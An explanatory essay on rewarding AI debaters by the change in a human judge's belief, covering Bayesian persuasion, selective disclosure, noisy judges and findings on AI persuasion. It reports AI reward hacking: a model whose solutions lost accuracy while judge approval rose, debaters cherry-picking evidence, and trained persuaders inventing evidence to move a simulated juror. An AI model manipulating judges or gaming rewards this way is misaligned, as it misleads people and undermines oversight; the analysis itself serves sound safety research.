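# Human attitude change as a reward signal for debate training

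## Debate training and the belief-shift reward

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people find hard to answer or check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for different answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or another model. The judge's response determines each debater's reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

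Most experiments with debate use questions that have a known answer, such as mathematics problems, so that researchers can check whether the judge chose the right side. On many other questions, such as whether a wealth tax is fair or whether eating meat is wrong, informed people disagree, and there is no agreed answer to score either side against. One candidate reward for debates on such questions is the change in the judge's belief. A debater would get a larger reward the further it moved the judge towards its assigned side. The behaviour this reward would encourage depends on what changes people's minds and how well anyone can measure the change.

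### The debate proposal

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

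Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point on which the debaters still disagree, rather than compare every destination on every ground.

The proposal rests on the hope that judging an argument is easier than answering the question. The 2018 paper supports this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to quick computations can answer only easy questions alone. If one system supplies an answer and evidence for it, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are quick to check. With two perfect opponents and enough rounds, the judge can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE,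 a class that includes both of these kinds of problem and that most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues stressed that this was only an analogy, and that the method also requires lies to be harder to defend than to refute. They also had doubts about human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, and they thought it easy to be sceptical that debate would work for complex moral questions.

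Debaters in the original design choose their own answers and may even agree, so the rules don't force anyone to lie. Many later experiments assign the sides instead. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training for consultancy was less useful to judges. Its explanation was that the judge never learns how strong the other answer is, cannot compare the two cases side by side, and is easier to exploit when nobody objects. The difference matters because most evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations that resemble consultancy more than debate.

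Developers would train debaters by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it will also reinforce behaviour that raises the score while defeating the purpose of the exercise, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

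In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model worked without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions fell. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers. On a contested proposition, they would have no agreed answer to check against, and the rising approval would look like success.

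### The belief-shift reward

Kenton and colleagues used a verdict reward, which depends on who wins, regardless of what the judge thought beforehand. In their debates, one player writes a solution and the other criticises it. They sampled the judge's decision eight times and averaged the votes. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, its writer earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

A belief-shift reward needs two readings. Let m0 be the judge's credence before the debate, that is, the probability the judge assigns to the proposition being true, and let mT be the credence after the final turn. The debater arguing for the proposition ("pro") and the debater arguing against it ("con") then earn:

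pro: mT − m0

con: −(mT − m0)

The two rewards always sum to zero, as in the original game. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) train on the same quantity in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, but with a single persuader and a simulated listener.

The two kinds of reward can point in opposite directions. Suppose that the verdict goes to whichever side the judge finds more probable at the end:

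| Judge's credence (%) | Verdict | Shift reward, pro | Shift reward, con |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before, 40 after | con wins | +30 | −30 |
| 45 before, 55 after | pro wins | +10 | −10 |
| 90 before, 70 after | pro wins | −20 | +20 |

In the first row, the judge starts out thinking the proposition very unlikely, and the pro debater brings them close to even odds. Under a verdict reward, the pro debater still loses. In the last row, the judge's belief in the proposition falls throughout the debate, but the pro debater wins because the judge began so firmly on its side.

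The reason to subtract a judge's starting belief from the reward is that a debater should not get credit for it. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that basing their own training reward on the level of belief would credit the persuader for receptiveness it did not create. This argument is especially strong for contested propositions, on which many judges already hold firm opinions.

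The subtraction also changes which side a debater has an incentive to choose. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models pick a side on moral and other subjective questions after reading a description of the judge. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour, even when it contradicted the view they had given earlier. That choice makes sense when the reward depends on the verdict. A belief-shift reward would instead favour choosing the side the judge currently rejects, since a judge whose belief in a side starts at 10 can move 90 points towards it, while one who starts at 90 can move only 10. Developers who adopted this reward would therefore have good reason to assign the sides.

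With simulated judges, the starting point, m0, may make no difference to training. Liu and colleagues use an algorithm that runs several attempts at the same scenario and scores each against the group's average. Every attempt meets the same simulated listener in the same initial state, so m0 cancels. For example, an attempt that ends at 40 beats one that ends at 35 by five points, with or without subtracting a starting value of 10 from both. Human judges can't forget one version of a debate before hearing another, so each attempt needs a new person with a new starting point. Without the subtraction, a debater would gain or lose depending on which judge they happened to get.

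### Attitude, credence and verdict

The definition above assumes that the judge reports a probability, but studies of persuasion usually don't collect one. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" on a scale from 0 to 100, and treated the answer as a belief. Strictly, the answer is an attitude, meaning a reported level of agreement. A credence is a probability, and a verdict is a choice between the sides. A juror can think it 80% likely that the defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit, because the law requires more certainty.

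For a factual claim, a judge's agreement rating probably stays close to the probability the judge assigns to the claim. Ratings of moral claims are harder to interpret. Suppose a judge's rating of "Eating meat is wrong" rises from 50 to 70 during a debate. The judge may have become more confident that eating meat is wrong, or may have been sure all along that it is slightly wrong and now think it more serious. The judge may also have come to condemn factory farming but not hunting, and be giving 70 as a rough average over the cases. A judge who holds that moral statements express feelings and are neither true nor false could also give a 70, without assigning the claim any probability.

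A belief-shift reward would give 20 points in each of these cases, but the difference between them matters for what debaters learn. For example, a vivid account of a slaughterhouse could make a judge disapprove much more strongly without changing any probability the judge assigns, and on an agreement scale the debater would still receive the full reward.

Asking participants directly for a probability would help, and researchers could test whether the answers behave like probabilities. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, whereas levels of agreement need not. But consistent answers can still be wrong. Moore and colleagues note that most of their propositions have no correct answer, which makes it difficult to pay participants for accuracy.

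Even when judges report their genuine credence, the change in percentage points is an uneven measure of how much an argument contributed. Evidence of a given strength produces the largest change in judges near the middle of the scale. A rational judge who moves from 10% to 40% has met evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by six. Moving from 90% to 99% takes stronger evidence, enough to multiply the odds by eleven, yet the reward is 9 points instead of 30.

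### Vote swings in human debates

People have competed to shift audience opinion for years. In the Oxford-style debates run by several public series, the audience votes for, against or undecided on a motion before the debate and again afterwards. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) examines 108 debates from one such series, the American Intelligence Squared. Each side's score is its share of the vote after the debate minus its share before, and the higher score wins. Both sides can gain because undecided voters may move to either side. In a debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 points and the side against gained 5.

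The side that wins by this rule may not be the side the audience believes. In June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. About two thirds of the audience agreed at the start. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, the vote then swung three points against the motion, and the opposing team won. A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) acknowledged in a notice that the audience still saw AI as an existential threat.

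IBM used the same measure for Project Debater, an AI system that debated people in front of live audiences. In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, IBM researcher Noam Slonim called the change in votes a reasonable measure. His team also asked audiences which side had better enriched their knowledge, and the system outscored its human opponents on that question in almost every debate. An audience can evidently find a speaker informative without being persuaded.

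Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence of what the rule favours. During the open discussion, eventual winners took up more of the points their opponents had introduced. Of 50 such points the researchers checked by hand, the opposing side challenged 26 and supported 7. Features of this kind predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging because it suggests that engaging with the other side helps to move an audience. But the correlation comes from debates among invited experts with reputations to protect, so it is weak evidence of what a model would discover after thousands of rounds of training.

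The economist Bryan Caplan won a debate under the rule but still called it "deeply flawed" in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results*, because someone who defends a position that nobody holds at the start cannot lose. Caplan also suspects that the most effective arguments sound good immediately but are not quite obvious. If a point is obvious, the first vote already reflects it, and if it needs a long explanation, the audience will not follow. This is an experienced debater's hunch, not a measured result, but it also applies to a belief-shift reward, since a debater gains only from points the judge had not yet taken into account.

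Audience members can easily falsify the first vote by voting against their real opinion at the start and for it at the end. Epstein describes this trick in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*, based on experience as director of the Soho Forum, another debate series that uses the rule. Before one debate, a newsletter post from the negative side urged readers to do this. The negative side won by 2.43 percentage points. Epstein found no real evidence that the post affected the outcome and thinks that such voters mostly cancel out, but treats any margin below 5 points as a tie. Of the forum's first 60 debates, 14 had margins below 5 points.

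A few people can distort the result of a debate by lying about their initial views. Suppose that 200 people vote before and after a debate, and five opponents of the motion pretend at first to support it. If they had voted honestly both times, they would have added nothing to either side's score. By lying in the first vote, they add 2.5 percentage points to their own side's gain and take 2.5 from the other's, which opens a gap of 5 points. A single judge in debate training would have even more power, since a false initial rating of 0 followed by an honest 90 registers as a shift of 90 points. Paid judges with no stake in the proposition have little reason to lie, but judges who care about the issue and know that their ratings will shape a model do have a reason.

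### Noise and stand-ins for human judges

Honest ratings also pose a problem, because people differ so much in how far they move. Moore and colleagues tracked ratings turn by turn in one-sided conversations between people and the model GPT-5. They sorted 84 of these records into a group of 44 people who moved by about 4 points on average and a group of 40 who moved by about 44. The difference between the groups alone produces a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. That figure is a starting point for two-sided debate, but it may differ there because the opponent's arguments may pull judges back.

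As an illustration, suppose that shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that one reply moves judges 2 points further on average than another. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of judges needed for each reply is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

If each reply had only one judge and the shifts followed a bell curve, the better reply would score higher about 53% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

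Reinforcement learning does not need each comparison to be conclusive, because it averages over many, but collecting them would still take a lot of human time. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on 1,800 scenarios, with four attempts at each and two passes through the set, for a total of 14,400 conversations. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the run would take 2,400 hours, and most of the data collected would be noise.

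Irving and colleagues expected human time to be scarce, so they proposed training a second model to predict the human judge's reward. This reward model can score most debates, and people need to judge only a sample. Researchers have already built one from human belief change in one-sided persuasion. The alternative is a simulated judge, usually a language model that plays a listener and reports its belief as the conversation goes on. Both are cheap to run and can score as many debates as training requires. However, a debater trained on either stand-in can exploit any difference between the stand-in and a person, in addition to the human weaknesses it could exploit when training on people.

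Recent simulators try to narrow that gap in different ways. Liu and colleagues give their simulated listener a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of pressure or an opinion tied to personal identity, and rules for how resistance builds up when the persuader repeats itself. After each turn, they measure how strongly the listener model leans towards "yes" when asked whether the persuader understands its worries and is persuasive, and whether the listener feels more open to the proposal than before. These are reasonable signs of progress in a sales or counselling conversation, but none of the questions is about whether a claim is true. A debater could therefore raise this measure of "belief" without changing anyone's credence in a proposition.

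Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, start from equations that psychologists and economists use to describe how people revise beliefs. One of these, due to the economist David Grether, can be written for a yes-or-no question as:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

When α and β both equal 1, this equation is Bayes' rule, the standard for rational updating. A β below 1 describes someone who underreacts to evidence. Another equation places the new belief between the old one and the rational one. The reward depends on which equation the judge follows. If a judge starts at 10% and hears an argument that should multiply the odds by six, a Bayesian judge moves to 40%, a shift of 30 points. A judge who moves only halfway stops at 25%, a shift of 15. With β at 0.5, the judge reaches about 21%,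 a shift of 11. Cheng and colleagues found that large models could follow such equations from instructions alone, while small ones needed training. Persuaders trained against a mixture of these listeners achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian ones. The advantage held when the target was GPT-5-mini, but that result doesn't show whether it would hold with people.

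Moore and colleagues compared simulators, including their own, with human records. Their simulator keeps an explicit network of related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims and nudges the beliefs those claims bear on before replying. A language model rated transcripts for human-likeness out of 100, giving their simulator 81, real people 80, and an ordinary prompted model 65. The simulators differed far less on a stricter test, which compared each one's final beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions.

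One persuader only repeated, turn after turn, that the proposition was true or false. This moved the ordinary simulated listener about 8 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised the listener's belief from 3% to 92%. Among six persuaders, five of them leading models, the repeater ranked second with the ordinary listener and last with the belief network. A debater trained against the ordinary listener could therefore learn to repeat its claim instead of arguing for it.

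All of these simulators respond to a single persuader. A simulator standing in for a debate judge would also have to weigh two cases against each other, and performing well in one-sided conversations does not show that it can.

No published work appears to have trained two opposing debaters on the belief shifts of human judges. The debater-training projects that Kenton and colleagues review, like their own, use reading comprehension or mathematics questions with known answers, and none rewards a change in human belief. The closest human data come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports 507 human judgments from several experiments. People stated which of two claims they believed and how confident they were, before and after reading an exchange between AI debaters or with a lone consultant. The claims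 were about science and technology and had correct answers, and the experiments involved no training.

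## When a change of belief tracks the truth

The argument for rewarding belief shift is that good evidence changes judges' minds, and true propositions have more good evidence behind them than false ones. Debaters who argue for true propositions will therefore move judges further on average, so the reward will favour the truth even though nobody has an answer key.

Both premises hold only under certain conditions. Judges have to respond to evidence in proportion to its strength, and debaters must have no easier way of getting the same response. The better evidence also has to reach the judge, who sees only what a debater with a stake in the outcome chose to present in the time available.

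### An ideal judge

The first case is a judge who updates by Bayes' rule and knows how the debater decides what to present. The judge's starting credences are also calibrated, so 30% of all the propositions they rate at 30% are true.

This judge cannot expect a debate to raise or lower their credence on average. If they expected to be more confident afterwards, they would already have reason to be more confident now. The debate may still change their credence a lot, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out, so the expected final credence equals m0, the credence before the debate.

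Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, built a theory of persuasion on this constraint. In their example, a judge thinks it 30% likely that a defendant is guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but cannot hide or distort the result. He gets the most convictions from a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result raises the judge's estimate of guilt to exactly 50%, which is enough to convict. This happens 60% of the time, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

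The prosecutor gains because he cares only about the verdict. With a belief-shift reward, the same test would average zero, since he would gain 20 points 60% of the time and lose 30 points 40% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain from a rational audience only if the payoff is not a linear function of the audience's belief. A belief-shift reward is linear, so no choice of investigation raises its average before an ideal judge, which is a real advantage over a verdict reward.

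The average change in belief is zero only when true and false propositions are pooled. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) shows how to separate them. When a calibrated judge ends at 80%, the proposition is true 80% of the time, so high final credences are more common when the proposition is true. If the judge's initial credence is m0, a final credence of q is q/m0 times as likely as it is overall when the proposition is true, and (1 − q)/(1 − m0) times as likely when it is false.

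Let V be the variance of the final credence, which measures how far the debate tends to move the judge in either direction. The average of the squared final credence is then m0² + V. Multiplying each final credence by the factor for true propositions and averaging gives:

average final credence if true = (m0² + V) ÷ m0 = m0 + V/m0

The same steps with the factor for false propositions give:

average final credence if false = m0 − V/(1 − m0)

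Suppose the judge starts at 50% and sees one signal that is right 80% of the time, such as a study that supports a true proposition four times in five and a false one once in five. The judge moves to 80% or to 20%, so V is 0.3², or 0.09. If the proposition is true, the judge ends at 80% in four cases out of five and at 20% in the fifth, which averages 68%. On average, the debater arguing for a true proposition therefore earns +0.18, and the debater arguing for a false one earns −0.18. More evidence widens this gap. In a companion paper, also titled *Posterior Probabilities* (2022), Hart and Rinott show that the average credence in a true proposition rises with every further observation and approaches 100%.

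So the argument holds for an ideal judge. But truth's advantage affects a debater's behaviour only if the debater can choose its side. When developers assign the sides, the debater argues the same side in every attempt at a given debate, so truth's advantage cancels out when attempts are compared, just as a simulated judge's starting point does. Training then favours whichever presentation moves the judge furthest, and it depends on the judge whether that is also the most honest one.

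Now suppose that the debater does choose, and that its own credence in the proposition is t. Weighting the two formulas by t and 1 − t gives the shift it should expect if it argues in favour:

expected shift = V × (t − m0) ÷ [m0 × (1 − m0)]

The result is positive whenever the debater is more confident than the judge. A debater that thinks a claim is 80% likely, facing a judge who thinks it is 90% likely, should argue against the claim even though the debater thinks it is probably true. So the reward encourages debaters to correct the judge, which is close to what a developer would want but different from encouraging them to defend what they believe. Saying very little can also be the best strategy. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik and colleagues, 2020) finds that a persuader facing an audience more favourable than the persuader thinks is justified may do best by offering no information.

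### A judge who overlooks selection

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report whatever he found. Suppose instead that the debater draws n signals, each right 80% of the time, and shows the judge one favourable signal if it has any and nothing otherwise. The judge naively takes the signal at face value, moving from 50% to 80%, and stays at 50% if shown nothing.

A debater who draws n signals finds at least one favourable signal with probability 1 − 0.2ⁿ if the proposition they argue for is true, and 1 − 0.8ⁿ if it is false. Each success is worth 30 points, so the true side leads by 30 × (0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ) points on average. The last column gives the credence of a judge who sees the same favourable signal but knows how many signals the debater drew.

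| Signals drawn | True side earns | False side earns | True side's lead | Credence if the judge allows for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 28.8 | 10.8 | 18.0 | 73% |
| 5 | 30.0 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 60% |
| 10 | 30.0 | 26.8 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 20 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 0.3 | 50% |

Even with a single draw, the false side gains on average, because the naive judge does not count a debater's silence against its side. The true side leads by 18 points, half its 36-point lead with an ideal judge. With 20 draws, a debater can find support for a false proposition almost 99% of the time, and the lead nearly disappears even though every signal the judge sees is genuine.

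A debater assigned sides at random would earn 15 points on average with one draw and nearly 30 with twenty. With an ideal judge, it would average zero in both cases, so any positive average must come from the judge's flaws. During training, developers would see the reward rise steadily as the debater learned to search harder, while the reward's connection with the truth weakened.

Knowing about the search protects the judge from being misled but does not recover the lost information. A judge who knows that the debater drew 20 signals barely changes their belief after seeing one of them, so an honest debater who used the same procedure would receive almost no reward.

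People fall somewhere between these two judges. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), 414 students played a game with urns. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender chose which balls to show a receiver, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and everyone knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

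When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers put the chance of red at 82% on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for an A drawn at random. When the sender had 50 balls and could show only one, receivers who saw an A put the chance at 64%. They allowed for the sender's choice of which ball to show, but not fully. Nearly every sender with 50 balls has an A to show, so if all of them showed their best ball, an A would leave the chances at about even. Some did not, which made an A more informative. Even so, after seeing one ball from a sender with 50, receivers' guesses were on average about 10 points higher than the senders' behaviour justified.

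A larger pool of evidence did not always make communication worse. When senders could show three balls, the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' guesses was 0.59 with three balls to choose from, 0.62 with ten, and 0.15 with fifty. Some choice can help an honest advocate present a strong case, but with enough choice a dishonest advocate can present the same case.

Some senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often refused to when it was yellow. In the version with 50 balls and three to show, they made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, against 65 for those who nearly always showed their best. Reinforcement learning would tend to remove this reluctance from AI debaters, because it lowers the score. Judges would then face debaters who are more selective than the senders in Farina and colleagues' experiment.

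Feedback also helped the receivers, who learned the urn's true colour after each of 30 rounds. In a simpler disclosure game, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld. Nobody can give a debate judge such feedback on a contested proposition.

A judge also would not know how hard an AI system had searched for evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a persuader who runs one public experiment and may then run more in private, showing only the results it likes. If the audience knows the maximum number of private experiments, the persuader can prove that it has hidden nothing by running that many uninformative ones and showing them all. If the audience is unsure of the maximum, it may suspect hidden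 results even when there are none. In the paper's main example, the persuader's payoff rises in steps, so it has no reason to keep searching once the audience's belief has passed the last step. A belief-shift reward increases with every additional point of credence, so further searching is worthwhile at any credence short of certainty.

Adding an opposing debater does not always solve the problem. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example with observations of 9 and 4 that average 5. One advocate shows only 9s, and the other shows an equal number of 4s. An audience that averages what it sees gets 6.5 instead of 5.

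### Truths that are hard to show

Even with a careful judge, a debate may be too short for the true side to make its case. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debates in which each side reveals verified facts to a judge who updates correctly on each fact but ignores why the debater picked it. In this model, some questions put the true side at a disadvantage. Suppose a proposition is true only if ten independent conditions all hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. Its defender has to establish all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them.

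The judge initially gives the claim a probability of about 0.1%. This rises to 3% after the debater establishes five of the conditions, and to 50% after nine. If the debate has room for only five facts, even the best possible debater arguing for the truth earns 3 points. Claims that a technology is safe often have this structure, because a single overlooked hazard can make them false.

Evidence can also be weaker when a proposition is true in a way that is hard to notice. A rise in the minimum wage could cost jobs through layoffs or because firms hire fewer people. Hart and Rinott give a numerical example with this structure. A proposition is true in two of three equally likely states, so the judge starts at 67%. In one of the true states, the evidence raises the judge's credence by about 5 points on average, and in the other it lowers it by about 1. Averaged over both true states, the judge's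 credence still rises. But if the jobs were lost through reduced hiring and people mainly look for layoffs, the debater with the correct answer should expect the judge to move away from it.

### What the judge already believes

The reward for a true proposition also depends on the judge's initial belief. The middle column below gives V/m0 for an ideal judge who sees a single signal that is right 80% of the time. The last column gives the largest reward possible with any amount of evidence.

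| Starting credence in a true proposition | Average reward from one signal | Largest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2 | 99 |
| 10% | 15.2 | 90 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 1 |

If a judge is already 99% confident in a true proposition, its defender could give an excellent explanation of why it is true and gain only a fiftieth of a point, while the opponent could gain up to 99 points by misleading the judge. Developers could avoid some of this by choosing propositions on which people are divided. But an evenly split population may consist of people who are each very sure, so the judge in a particular debate may still start out nearly certain.

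When the judge is badly wrong, early signals earn the debater little reward. If the judge gives a true proposition only a 1% chance, the first good signal earns about 2 points on average, and it takes four favourable signals, with none against, to bring the judge above 50%. If the judge starts at exactly 0%, no evidence will change their belief. Training on short debates, with time for only one or two signals, would therefore give a debater little reason to try to correct a serious error.

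Moral propositions are harder still, because there may be no fact for belief to track. The formulas compare cases in which a proposition is true with cases in which it is false, so they do not apply if "Eating meat is wrong" is neither. A coherent judge who assigns the claim a probability still cannot expect that probability to move in a particular direction, so a debater that reliably pushes such judges towards its assigned side is exploiting some weakness in their judgment. But if there is no fact, reducing that shift would not bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

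One could replace truth with another target, such as the view the judge would reach after hearing every relevant consideration. The judge's credence would then be the probability they assign to eventually agreeing, and the same mathematics would apply. This seems a reasonable target for a moral debate, but nobody can observe the final view, and it may depend on the order in which the judge hears the arguments. Different judges may also reach different final views, so the reward would favour different sides depending on the judge. The argument works better for the factual questions that moral views depend on, such as whether fish feel pain.

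### Learning and exploitation

A defender of the reward can reply that real judges are not calibrated experts. Most people know little about most contested questions, so a well-informed debater ought to change their beliefs a lot. Large average shifts may simply mean that the judges learned something.

A debater can earn a positive average reward without exploiting the judges. Suppose that judges give a certain kind of claim a 10% chance of being true when 60% of such claims are true. If they see one signal per claim that is right 80% of the time, and update on it perfectly, the debater arguing in favour still gains about 8 percentage points on average. The judges' only error is their starting estimate, which the debate helps to correct.

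But ignorance alone does not produce a positive average. A judge who knows nothing about a question and starts at 50% should move far up if the claim is true and far down if it is false, whichever side the debater was on. The average can be positive only if judges' initial beliefs are wrong in a consistent direction, or if debaters persuade judges more than the evidence supports.

A judge's change of belief is learning to the extent that it would remain if the judge knew how the debater had chosen its evidence, and the rest is exploitation. Dai and colleagues make a related distinction between a "naive belief", the credence of someone who assumes that the persuader has shown everything, and the credence that takes possible concealment into account. In the example with five draws, the naive judge moves from 50% to 80%, while a judge who knew about the search would stop at 60%. About 10 of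 the 30 points are therefore learning and the other 20 are exploitation, but the reward counts them equally. With twenty draws, nearly all 30 points are exploitation.

Researchers could look for exploitation without knowing which propositions are true. They could take many propositions on which judges start near 50%, and have some judges hear only a persuader in favour and others only a persuader against. If the starting credences were generally too low, learning would help the persuaders in favour and hurt those against. If persuaders on both sides received large positive average rewards, the judges' initial ignorance would be a poor explanation.

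Wei and colleagues report shifts in belief large enough that it matters in practice whether they track the truth. They trained two small models to argue for conviction in historical criminal trials before a simulated juror. In one setting, the juror started every case at 10%. Before training, the models moved the juror by 49 and 37 points on average. After training, both moved the juror by 86 points, to about 96%.

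The researchers chose the 10% to represent a stubborn juror, so some of that movement may be a proper response to strong evidence. But training added no evidence to the case files, so either the untrained models had left a lot of good evidence unused, or the trained ones had learned to raise belief further than the files justified. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, because the trained models also invented more evidence. Wei and colleagues found that both logical appeals and misrepresentation went with larger shifts, so the reward gave the models no reason to prefer logical appeals. Since the models argued only for conviction, these results do not allow a comparison between opposing sides. People might also be harder to move than the simulated juror, especially with a defence lawyer present.

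Another way to check for learning is to test what the judge knows. Kovařík and Carey mention a proposal to measure a discussion's contribution by how much it improves people's scores on an exam. For a contested proposition, the exam could be limited to related facts that people agree on, such as how much revenue a wealth tax raised in countries that tried one. A judge whose belief moved 30 points but who answers no better than before has probably learned little. Even a judge who improves may have learned only the facts that suited one side.

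## Information density

A belief-shift reward favours whatever moves judges, and in the largest experiments on AI persuasion, models moved people further when they made more factual claims. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) defines information density as the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation. The count includes false claims, and despite the name it is a total rather than a rate per word or minute, so a conversation can score higher just by going on longer.

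An argument can contain many checkable claims without being relevant or good. A debater arguing that a wealth tax is fair could say that Norway, Spain and Switzerland tax net wealth. That sentence contains three checkable claims, but none of them bears on fairness. A 100-word explanation of why people with equal means should pay equal tax might be a much better argument, even though it contains nothing to look up.

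### Prompts that ask for evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging messages with a model that argued for it. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This measure is close to an average belief shift, although the ratings are of attitudes rather than credences. The findings apply most directly to consultancy because the model had no opponent.

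Each conversation was randomly assigned one of eight prompts. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. Moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing, both did worse than the basic prompt, despite their good reputation among persuasion researchers.

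The prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points per additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

Across all combinations of model, prompt and training method, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in average persuasion. This rose to 75% when the researchers included only models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively. Because these percentages describe differences between averages, they explain little of why one person moves 40 points and another does not move at all. Such individual differences would make up most of the variation a developer sees in the ratings of individual judges.

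### A reward model trained on belief change

One part of the study comes close to using a belief-shift reward. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with people to predict from any partial conversation how persuasive the whole would be. They then used this model as a reward model. At each turn the persuading model generated 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

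This selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3 on two open models from Meta's Llama family. The number of claims rose by 1.15 per conversation, although making more claims was not a goal of the procedure. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference to persuasion.

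A reward model may learn to count factual claims more easily than it learns to recognize good arguments. The training data held about 80 conversations per issue on average. Because individual attitudes change so unpredictably, 80 conversations provide little evidence about which argument on, say, rail fares is best. But all 56,283 conversations provide some evidence about whether factual claims help in general. The training data for a debate reward model would have the same imbalance unless developers collected a very large number of human judgments on each proposition.

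Still, extra claims probably account for only part of the 2.32-point gain. At 0.30 points each, the 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Either each claim persuaded more when it came from a Llama model, or the reward model also favoured replies that were persuasive for other reasons. The share of accurate claims fell by about two percentage points, so the selected replies were not simply better informed.

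The more advanced models gained much less, about 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. In one experiment the reward model made no difference to them, and in the other it added 0.80 points and 0.32 claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write replies that are too similar for selection to matter. The reason is clearer from a formula for the expected gain at a single turn:

gain ≈ ρ × σ × c

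Here σ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true persuasive effects, and ρ is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's predictions. The last term, c, depends on the number of drafts. If the effects are normally distributed, c is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Going from 12 drafts to 20 therefore raises the gain by only 15%, while halving σ halves the gain.

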